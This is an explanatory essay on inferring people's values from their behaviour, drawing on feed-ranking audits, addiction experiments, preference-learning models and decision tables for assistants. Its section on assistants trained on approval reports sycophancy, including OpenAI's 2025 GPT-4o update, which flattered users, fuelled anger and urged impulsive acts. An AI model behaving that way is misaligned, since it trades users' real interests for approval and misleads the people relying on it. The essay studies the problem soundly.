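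The comparison with friend suggestions is weaker evidence that speed is to blame. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also asked a different question about suggested friends, how familiar each person was, so we don't know how much users wanted to connect with them. The laboratory experiment isolates the effect of speed much better, but its choices were hypothetical.

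### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a list of the latest tweets from the accounts a user follows. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each version of their timeline. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

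Overall, users rated the tweets Twitter picked slightly higher than those in the simple list, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they rated the political tweets Twitter picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the simple list, and those picks were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, Twitter's picks expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with the simple list. A company that looked only at time spent would conclude that the ranking was giving people what they wanted.

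Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what users said they wanted. They took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. They contained about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's did.

This result suggests that people's considered preferences aren't always fairer than their clicks. On Facebook, users' ratings favoured their own race or religion less than the feed did, but on Twitter, ranking by users' ratings favoured their own political side more than the engagement ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case giving people time to think wouldn't remove it. They also had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, half of which Twitter's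 algorithm had selected, and people might welcome civil tweets from the other side if more were available. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their timelines at a single moment.

In April 2026 Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia published a smaller study of Americans aged 18 to 24, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them more. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post on social media and was then shown many similar ones.

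The researchers interviewed 20 participants and asked each to build an ideal news feed for an imagined user. These feeds had less in common with a ranking by popularity than random feeds did. The results don't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. The tasks may also have measured different things. Someone might give coins to the news they think they *ought* to read, but choose posts for an imagined user based on what they think is good for other people. Two participants approached the task as a company might and picked posts to hold the user's attention.

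### Paying to be locked out

These studies rely on what people say they want. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) instead tested whether people would restrict their own future use, much as some smokers in the Philippines put money at risk to help themselves quit. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits that took effect the next day and that they usually couldn't override immediately.

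Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using the limits to the end of the study. Average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. Like the smokers' deposits, this is evidence of time inconsistency.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had never been paid, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Using the two results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or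 48 minutes a day. The estimate is higher than the 22 minutes that the limits saved because the model includes the build-up of habits over time.

The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they think merely offering the limits would have had less effect. The estimate is also an average, and people vary widely. In a 2026 report, also called *Digital addiction*, the same three economists estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform's log would record every minute of use, but not which minutes the user would rather have spent elsewhere. The experiment didn't identify which posts filled those minutes either, and a ranking algorithm would need that information.

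### What twelve seconds of viewing can mean

Brown thinks the problem goes deeper than overuse. In Frankfurt's terms, a feed that learns from behaviour can't track people's second-order desires, which are their desires about what to want. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Social media feeds rank posts mainly by behavioural signals such as clicks, likes and viewing time.
2. The same behaviour can go with very different second-order desires.
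3. A feed therefore can't infer users' second-order desires from these signals.
4. So feeds "by design" encourage people to act against their second-order desires.

To illustrate the second premise, Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. They might have enjoyed the second video and want more like it. The video might have caught their eye even though they think such videos are a waste of time and would prefer the kind they skipped, or a different kind. They might have hated it but been unable to look away. Or they might not have watched it, because their spouse had started talking to them. The log contains the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown adds that stopping at a flashy video is barely a decision, so it is odd to treat it as better evidence than what users say about themselves.

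A longer record would help with some of these cases. The spouse won't interrupt during the same kind of video every time, so these accidents should roughly average out over a few hundred views. Someone who prefers the videos they skipped may eventually search for them. But a person who watches such videos every night, and wishes every night that they didn't, is in the same position as Bob the smoker. The longer this continues, the more confidently the feed will predict that they will watch another. The third step of the argument is therefore right about the second-order desires that people regularly fail to act on, which worry Brown most.

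The fourth step is less secure, because a signal can be misleading in some cases and still be useful. Agan and colleagues found that the posts users said they wanted to see tended to rank higher in News Feed. Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse to American users at about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that platforms are each worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users. About 42% of their participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so more of what they already get may be roughly what these people want.

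Platforms don't rely entirely on engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues say that social media companies regularly survey users about how satisfied they are, and Brown accepts that no real platform optimises only for engagement. The formula's penalties for clickbait and low-quality news should keep some regrettable posts out of people's feeds, but they are the same for everyone, so they reflect the platform's opinion of a post rather than what a particular user would like to be drawn to. Milli and colleagues add that platforms seldom have a user's survey answer or "do not recommend" click for a given post, so engagement remains the main target.

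This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Brown's. Engagement is a biased measure of what people want, and the bias is worst where people react strongly to things they would rather not see, as with the political tweets. None of the audits directly measured second-order desires, and a user who says they want more angry tweets about politics may still wish they didn't want them.

Brown also gives an example of behaviour revealing something that a survey would probably have missed. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". If the two companies had asked her what she wanted, she might never have seen these suggestions. Brown warns that people can also draw false conclusions from their feeds, for example when a feed recommends something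 because of where they live. House could decide for herself whether the recommendations were right about her, but a feed that only counts her clicks cannot record what she decided.

### Assistants trained on approval

Users usually rate a chat assistant's reply before they have lived with its consequences. A thumbs-up can therefore be poor evidence of what they value, even though it is a more deliberate judgment than twelve seconds of viewing. Suppose someone who is furious with their boss asks for help writing a resignation letter to send tonight. A reply that praises their courage and drafts the letter might get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a reply that suggests waiting until morning. Training on these ratings would make the first reply more common, even if most users would have been glad of the second by the end of the week. AI developers call a model's tendency to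 flatter or agree with its users *sycophancy*.

This became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

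OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The resignation letter shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives the cautious reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4, while the approval signal gives them 0.6 and 0.8. The cautious reply then scores 0.6 overall, however the signals are weighted. If approval has a tenth of the total weight, the flattering reply scores only 0.44, but if approval has six-tenths, it scores 0.64 and training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also called its explanation an early assessment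 and said that other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past chats, may have contributed, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI says that before the release it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although its written rules for its models already discouraged it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The user test was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of immediate approval that the training had rewarded.

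OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to learn much about how its users felt later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides broader evidence. It examines real conversations with an AI assistant that had the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, for every type of disempowerment the study considered.

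Ratings were lower, however, when a conversation contained markers that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. These markers often included signs of regret. Ratings may therefore reflect harm reasonably well once the user has noticed it, but not while the advice still feels good. The study can't establish this, because it compares different conversations rather than the same person's ratings of the same advice at different times. It also includes only conversations that users chose to rate, and some of those with potential for harm may have turned out well. But it does identify a risk that developers who train on these ratings will reward their models for replies that users come to regret.

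Some effects of sycophancy might never appear in the ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who had talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the course of the study. The paper attributes this to the AI understanding people without any effort on their part, which raises the standard by which they judge their friends and family. Lower satisfaction doesn't prove that they had lost something they valued, since some may have realised that their friends were poor listeners. Either way, a user could sincerely rate every chat highly, and the developer couldn't tell from those ratings how the user's time with friends and family had changed.

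## Ways to infer values instead of behaviour

A developer who suspects that a chatbot is making its users lose something they care about could try to find out by modelling the mistakes people make, deciding that some of their choices count for more than others, asking them, or working out one value from another. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every such method needs a normative assumption, so we should judge each method by how believable its assumption is as well as by its results.

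### Modelling the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start from the softmax rule and add two human weaknesses. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination of values, beliefs, discounting and noise:

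P(values, beliefs, discounting, noise | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, beliefs, discounting, noise) × P(values, beliefs, discounting, noise)

Suppose someone takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where they started, so someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have done better to go there. Under the model, the person either chooses very erratically or is a naive discounter who values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to keep walking.

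The normative assumption here is that a person's values are the ones they would have without the discounting, so the extra pull of a nearby doughnut is an error. Evans and colleagues tested whether people make the same assumption. They showed 50 people three trips by a diner, who went to the doughnut shop on the first and third. On the second, the diner went to the café by a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop. The model with time inconsistency gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of the human judges thought so. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts.

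The judges clearly weren't just counting visits. But the margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single trip and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked those explanations similarly. Agreement with human judges shows that the model makes the same assumptions they do, but those assumptions could still be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

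Steinhardt and Evans use the example of Alice to show how much the behavioural model can matter. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, but she relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a perfect planner would either do the task on the first day or never do it.

They ran two inference programs on Alice's choices. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because its model could fit the whole sequence only if she chose very erratically. The other program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not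 caring.

An invented example shows how she can care a lot and still wait. Suppose the work has a value of −1 to her on the day she does it and brings a reward worth 4 two days later. She weights anything t days away by 1 ÷ (1 + t).

| When she does the work | Cost, as she weighs it now | Reward, as she weighs it now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −1 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Tomorrow | −0.5 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 0.50 |
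| The day after tomorrow | −0.33 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 0.47 |

Each day, working tomorrow seems best to her. On the ninth day she can no longer put the work off, and 0.33 is better than the 0 she would get for giving up, so she works. An assistant that used the first program might have cancelled her reminders on day six, although finishing was worth four times as much to her as avoiding the work.

The second program could also go wrong. If Alice didn't care about the paper and finished it only because her supervisor phoned on day eight, a model that left out the phone call might classify her as a procrastinator. Skalse and Abate's example of the gym member also showed that knowing exactly how someone discounts the future may not be enough to identify the best plan for them.

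Mistakes can even make values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone stands near a hole, with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one they want. An optimist risks falling in and heads straight for the reward they prefer. The observer can infer that preference only if they know the person is an optimist.

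### Learning the mistakes from data

Usually nobody knows which bias a person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead blamed hyperbolic discounting could conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

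Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network as the behavioural model. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and then separately tried two further assumptions. One was that the person is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. The other was that they already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks, so the network could learn the person's biases from those tasks and apply them to the rest.

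They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated agent, including procrastinators and short-sighted or overconfident planners, moving around random grids. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that someone would get by acting perfectly on the inferred values. Assuming the agents were optimal gave 67% on average, and assuming the softmax rule gave 80%. The network scored 86% with the near-optimal starting point and 90% when it could learn from tasks with known rewards.

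They also removed the near-optimal starting point, and compared the network with a fixed planner that had no biases. The results for the naive procrastinator were:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly on new grids | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no starting assumption | 71% | 3% |
| Network that starts near optimal | 62% | 88% |
| Fixed planner without biases | 25% | 96% |

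The method that predicted the procrastinator's moves most accurately learned almost nothing about its values, while the least accurate method recovered them almost perfectly. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because several moves are often equally good. The fixed planner isn't reliable either, since it earned only 9% when the agent had no bias but chose noisily. Still, a researcher who chose a method by its predictions would have chosen the worst one for learning the procrastinator's values.

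It is hard to find tasks where we already know what a real person wants. Daniel Filan, interviewing Rohin Shah for a podcast, suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, whatever the person thinks of the prize. But this assumes that people weigh small chances correctly, and misjudging chances is one of the biases the network is supposed to learn.

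Shah also told Filan that he had come to see the softmax rule as a reasonable default, even though it treats a mistake someone makes every time as something they wanted to do.

Later work has tried to correct for particular biases. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that infers people's values together with their mistaken beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies the assumed consistency, β, from one response to the next. Suppose raters tend to prefer long answers. When a rater picks the longer of two answers, a low β gives that choice little weight, but when a rater picks the shorter one despite the bias, the choice can count in full. Lowering β for the whole question would also discount the better judgement of the rater who picked the shorter answer.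 The method still requires someone to decide that preferring long answers is a bias.

People who are still learning cause a different problem. Suppose all we know about a learner is that their choices fall short of the best ones by an average amount that shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that we can then infer which action the learner likes best in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the other actions.

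Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could detect that someone is biased. Suppose one café makes good coffee 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, and a customer fails to notice a quarter of the good cups. The customer experiences good coffee 60% of the time at the first café and 37.5% at the second. They will therefore choose exactly as an unbiased customer would if the cafés really made good coffee at those lower rates. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't taste the coffee, can only guess whether the customer is biased or the coffee is worse.

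Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can do better by intervening if the customer has confirmation bias and explains away bad cups from a café they already believe is good. The observer arranges a run of bad coffee there. An unbiased customer gives up on the café, while a biased one keeps going back. The test doesn't work on the customer who only overlooks good cups, because that customer notices every bad one and gives up too.

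Deliberately disappointing people is an unattractive way to learn about them, and the result needs careful interpretation. Someone might put up with bad coffee because the café's owner is a friend, and the test would wrongly classify them as biased.

### Deciding which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel's theory of addiction treats some drug use as a mistake. They later proposed a way to judge people's welfare without modelling their mistakes in detail. They describe each choice by the available options and the conditions in which the person chose, such as how a question was worded or whether a cue was present. An analyst then decides which of these situations are *welfare-relevant*. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available in a welfare-relevant situation.

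Suppose a smoker always abstains on holiday, always smokes at the pub, and always gives their cigarettes to a friend when planning an evening in advance. If all three situations count, neither smoking nor abstaining is better, because the smoker sometimes chooses each. If the analyst excludes the pub, abstaining is better. The analyst might exclude it because brain research suggests that cues make the smoker overestimate how much pleasure a cigarette will bring.

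The method doesn't need to assume that a perfectly rational agent is hidden inside the smoker, an idea Infante and colleagues criticised. It can also leave a question open when the remaining choices conflict. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices alone can't settle which conditions to exclude, so the analyst has to bring in a view about what is good for people. The method also can't help Bob much. If he smokes on holiday, at home and at the pub, excluding the pub leaves a record in which he always prefers to smoke.

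Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to find choices that may not reflect what people value. Platforms record several kinds of behaviour, and some involve more thought than others. Clicking on an article may be nearly automatic, while reading it to the end is more deliberate. If people click on celebrity gossip far more often than they finish it, but finish most of the gardening articles they open, then clicks are probably a worse guide to what they want for gossip than for gardening. Psychologists have ways to measure how automatic a behaviour is, so a platform wouldn't have to rank its signals by guesswork.

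Giving more weight to the more deliberate signals would help, but even these may be partly automatic, so the platform has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate what people would choose with full deliberation. In Agan and colleagues' first film experiment, users favoured their own group by 2.7 places when hurried and by about one place when unhurried. Suppose hurried choices score 3 for automaticity, unhurried choices 2 and fully deliberate choices 1. A straight line through the two results implies that fully deliberate choices would favour the *other* group by 0.7 places. If each step instead divides the favouritism by the same factor, people would still favour their own group by about 0.4 places. Kleinberg and colleagues say that deciding between such curves requires precise mathematical models, which psychology mostly lacks.

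Their other proposal is to survey a small number of people and apply the answers to many others. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users and finds that people over 40 regret 70% of the gambling videos they watch to the end, but only 10% of the cookery videos. It could then adjust the ranking for millions of similar users without surveying them. This assumes that people's considered answers are a better guide to what they value than their viewing is, and that the link between the answers and the viewing stays the same after the ranking changes.

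A survey also gives the platform information about only the average member of each group. If two 50-year-old men watch the same gambling videos and only one of them regrets it, the platform will treat them identically. To tell them apart, it would need information beyond what they watch.

Kleinberg and colleagues are right that partial corrections can be useful, as search engines show. Eye-tracking studies have found that people tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would suit them better. Suppose everyone looks at the top result and 30% click on it, while only 20% look at the fifth result and half of those click. The top result gets three times as many clicks, but people who see the fifth are more likely to click on it. Correcting for this requires only the assumption that being higher on the page doesn't make a result more useful, which hardly anyone would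 dispute.

### Asking people

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, doubt that people can simply state what they want from a feed, because they often haven't worked it out and their goals change. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, that asks people what they want while they are watching. A user might ask for more science facts and fewer video games. The extension uses AI models to compare upcoming videos with these preferences and asks the user about unclear cases. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it offers to add a preference for avoiding them. It also periodically summarises what users have been watching.

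Compass then edits the feed, removing videos the user wants to avoid and sometimes inserting ones they want. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something they asked for, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. YouTube learns mainly from behaviour, so Compass has to simulate viewing that matches what users say they want.

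In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign their feeds. The Compass users revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven made one revision between them, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 59% of viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% for the other version. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

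The trial shows that people will say much more about what they want when prompted. It is weaker evidence that their feeds now match their values. Compass adds videos that fit the stated preferences, so we would expect a higher share of such videos if the software works. Most of the preferences concerned topics, such as New York restaurants or the history of the Beatles. Participants seldom mentioned how compulsively they watched, which may be what they would most like to change. Compass treats preferences stated between videos as reflective, but people may not have time then to reflect on much more than the next video.

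In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer motives from what people do on their computers, because people struggle to explain their motives even when asked. Their system takes screenshots as a person works, and a language model describes what the person did. Another model looks for groups of these observations that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and suggests a motive for each group, first within single days and then across days. The same observation can support different explanations. For instance, a morning of administrative chores might suggest overcommitment if the person has also volunteered for extra duties, but procrastination if they have left more important work unfinished.

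Nine participants rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mainly reported facts and habits. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the new statements 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, and the earlier system's statements −0.37. The new statements scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but this difference could be due to chance. In a second test, 12 other people rated actions an AI assistant proposed to take for them. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

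Some of the errors were about values. One participant spent time cooking with friends that he could have spent on research, and the system flagged this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that anything was wrong. Another participant said that several statements were skewed because the system had recorded her only during spring break. The language model supplies the normative assumption about which conflicts in their lives people ought to resolve.

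The test of accuracy was also a self-report. A statement that someone wants to learn but has taken on too many commitments would fit many students, so it would help to know how highly participants rate statements about somebody else. People can also be wrong about themselves in more specific ways, like the cocaine users who hadn't noticed that they favoured one button, or the teenage smokers who wrongly expected to have stopped within five years.

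Asking people what they value can itself introduce errors. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell which preferences a person already had and which they adopted from its suggestions. Both Compass and Zhao's system make suggestions. The man who cooked with friends began to wonder whether his life was in disarray, and a less confident person might have agreed that it was and stopped inviting them over.

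### Using the structure of values

No survey can ask about everything, so the rest of a person's values have to be predicted from a limited sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the "value generalization problem" and proposes solving it by inferring values from other values. For example, hardly anyone has watched how Emmanuel Macron's cousin behaves around scorpions, but we can be confident that the cousin wouldn't want one in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things people value, such as their health.

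In simplified form, his formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each impact is how much the person believes o changes the expected value of some further outcome x. For example, Miriam doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, but she values avoiding flu at 100 units and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. Being vaccinated is therefore worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 units to her. An assistant that knew this could infer that she would be just as happy with a nasal spray that worked equally well, which it couldn't do if it had learned only that she values injections.

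The method assumes that people value things in proportion to how well those things serve their other goals. This is often true, but it can fail in cases such as addiction. A smoker may value good health and know that cigarettes damage it, yet still want one. Inferring people's goals from the means they choose is also uncertain, since Miriam may have had the vaccine because her employer required it.

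The formula also raises the question of whose beliefs to use. Suppose a smoker gets 5 units of enjoyment from smoking and values avoiding a serious illness at 200 units. If he thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 5 − 2 = 3 units to him. If the true increase is 30 points, the formula gives 5 − 60 = −55. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help such a person smoke and leaves the question open. Most people would probably want the system to tell him the facts first. The proposal is also still theoretical, and no experiment has shown how well a system could recover these connections from real people.

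Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's reasons as well as how they rank options. Someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, but a list of preferences can't record that reason. Written principles can, but they have no agreed structure, so an AI system may interpret them differently each time. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which set rules for what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about.

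In a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. A simple survey might only ask whether ChatGPT should recommend an abortion, and an open question might produce slogans. The model counts people's criteria as values only if they aren't merely a means to something else.

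An interview like this could help with the smoker who has his second cigarette of the day at lunch outside with a friend. If asked what matters to him about that half hour, he might mention the friend and the fresh air but not the cigarette. An assistant could then help him keep the lunches whether or not he quit.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also want such models to separate values like love and community from signals like passing fads and addictions. This works well for someone who hates their addiction, but not for Jake, the cocaine user who Pickard believes really does value the drug. A model that could never record an addiction as a value would be wrong about him, even if Pickard is right that he would be better off valuing something else.

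## What a system should do under each goal

Whether a system should predict a smoker's behaviour or learn what the smoker values depends on its purpose. Suppose someone smokes on nine occasions out of ten, leaves work at six and usually craves a cigarette on the way home. A shop's stock software, a self-driving car, a shopping app, a personal assistant and a program that imitates the smoker could all predict that craving, but they should respond to it differently.

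### One smoker, several systems

The corner shop uses a demand forecaster to decide how many packets of cigarettes to order. If the forecast is wrong, packets go unsold or customers leave without one, whether they wanted to buy on impulse or after long thought. Suppose 100 regular customers each buy a packet a day, and 68 of them would like to quit. If the forecaster left out those 68 because they don't value smoking, it would predict sales of 32 packets, and the shop would run out. The forecaster should count the packets people buy because of a six o'clock craving, and it should not try to change whether they smoke.

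The smoker is standing at the kerb across the road from the shop as a self-driving car approaches. The car has to predict whether they will step out. Knowing that a craving makes people careless may help, but knowing whether the smoker approves of smoking would not. Hitting the smoker would be far worse than slowing down unnecessarily. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they step out, and that a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 units and slowing down as a loss of 1. Driving on at full speed then has an expected loss of 100, so the car should slow down. The calculation assumes that the smoker wants to stay alive, but nobody needs to infer that value from a log.

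The shop's recommender is harder to classify because its goal depends on what the shop wants. If the shop only wants sales this evening, a forecast of who will buy is enough, and an ignored offer is an error. If the shop wants customers to be glad of what they bought, an offer that a customer accepts and later regrets is also an error, and the sales record won't show it. A recommender with this second aim should show cigarettes to adults who search for them, but it shouldn't time a discount for six, when this customer finds it hardest to refuse.

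A personal assistant works for the smoker, so it needs to know what they value. It can fail by helping them smoke when they would rather stop, or by getting in their way when they would rather smoke. Knowing what the user values matters more when an assistant runs all day, because it can act before anyone asks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that work across a user's apps. The user gives them goals and decides what they may do on their own.

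The right goal for an imitator depends on why someone wants the imitation. In a simulation of how people would respond to a tobacco tax, the simulated smoker should give in to cravings as often as the real one does, but a program that acts on the smoker's behalf should not. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes personal language models that emulate a user's values and preferences to "amplify" the user, not replace them. If such a model bought cigarettes every evening for someone trying to quit, it would represent them badly, even though it copied their behaviour accurately. Gwern also proposes asking the user questions as well as learning from what they write. This should help the model learn that the smoker wants to quit, because a record of their evenings mostly shows them giving in.

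| System | What it has to get right | What counts as an error | What to do about the craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Behaviour | Too many or too few packets | Order enough stock |
| Self-driving car | Behaviour | Failing to foresee a step into the road, or braking for nothing | Slow down |
| Recommender for sales | Behaviour | An offer the customer ignores | Send the discount at six |
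| Recommender for satisfied customers | Values | A purchase the customer regrets | Answer searches, but don't time offers to the craving |
| Personal assistant | Values, with forecasts for planning | Working against what the smoker cares about | Do what they agreed beforehand, or ask |
| Imitator in a simulation | Behaviour | Any departure from what the person would do | Smoke |
| Imitator acting for the smoker | Values | Copying a choice the smoker rejects | Buy cigarettes only if the smoker wants it to |

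Under the sales goal, the recommender should offer the discount at six, which is a reason to think a shop shouldn't give it that goal alone.

### Using a forecast to serve someone's values

The assistant needs a forecast as well as an account of the smoker's values. Suppose it is choosing a route home for them. They smoke on 90% of walks past the shop and on 30% of walks through the park, which take five minutes longer. Let a cigarette be worth −6 units to someone who wants to quit and 2 units to someone who values smoking:

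| Route | Forecast of smoking | Expected value if they want to quit | Expected value if they value smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the shop | 90% | −5.4 | 1.8 |
| Through the park | 30% | −1.8 | 0.6 |

The forecast is the same for both people, but the park route is better for the smoker who wants to quit and the shop route is better for the other person. The assistant needs the smoker's values to identify the aim, which is quitting, and the forecast to determine that the park route would help.

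The assistant also has to keep its forecast of what the smoker will do separate from what the smoker values. Software that treats behaviour as value will reason that the smoker usually smokes and must therefore want to, so it will choose the route past the shop. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake, as a well-meaning friend who has never smoked might. If it assumes that the smoker, who wants to quit, will therefore walk past the shop without going in, it will choose the same route because it is shorter.

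### When the assistant should ask

Now suppose the assistant doesn't know which kind of smoker it is working for. It gives a 30% chance that the person values smoking. This is close to the 32.3% of American adult smokers who did not want to quit in 2022, although someone can have no wish to quit without valuing cigarettes. The assistant could offer to add a packet to tonight's grocery delivery. The offer is worth 2 if the person values smoking and −6 if they don't. Saying nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.5, because questions are a nuisance, and for now we can assume that it always leads to the right act:

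offer: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−6) = −3.6

say nothing: 0

ask: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.1

Asking is slightly better than silence, and both are much better than the offer.

By contrast, a system that earns 1 point for each accepted offer only needs to predict whether the smoker will accept. If the smoker accepts 90% of the time, offering scores an average of 0.9 and staying silent scores 0, so the system makes the offer. Learning more about the smoker's values would not change this, even if the system became certain that the smoker wanted to quit, because those values don't affect its score.

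Asking isn't always best for the assistant. If p is the probability that the person values smoking and c is the cost of asking, the offer is worth 8p − 6 and the question is worth 2p − c. Asking is therefore better than silence when p is above c/2, and better than offering when p is below 1 − c/6:

| Cost of asking | Say nothing if p is | Ask if p is | Offer if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 5% | 5–98% | Above 98% |
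| 0.5 | Below 25% | 25–92% | Above 92% |
| 1.0 | Below 50% | 50–83% | Above 83% |
| 1.5 or more | Below 75% | Never | Above 75% |

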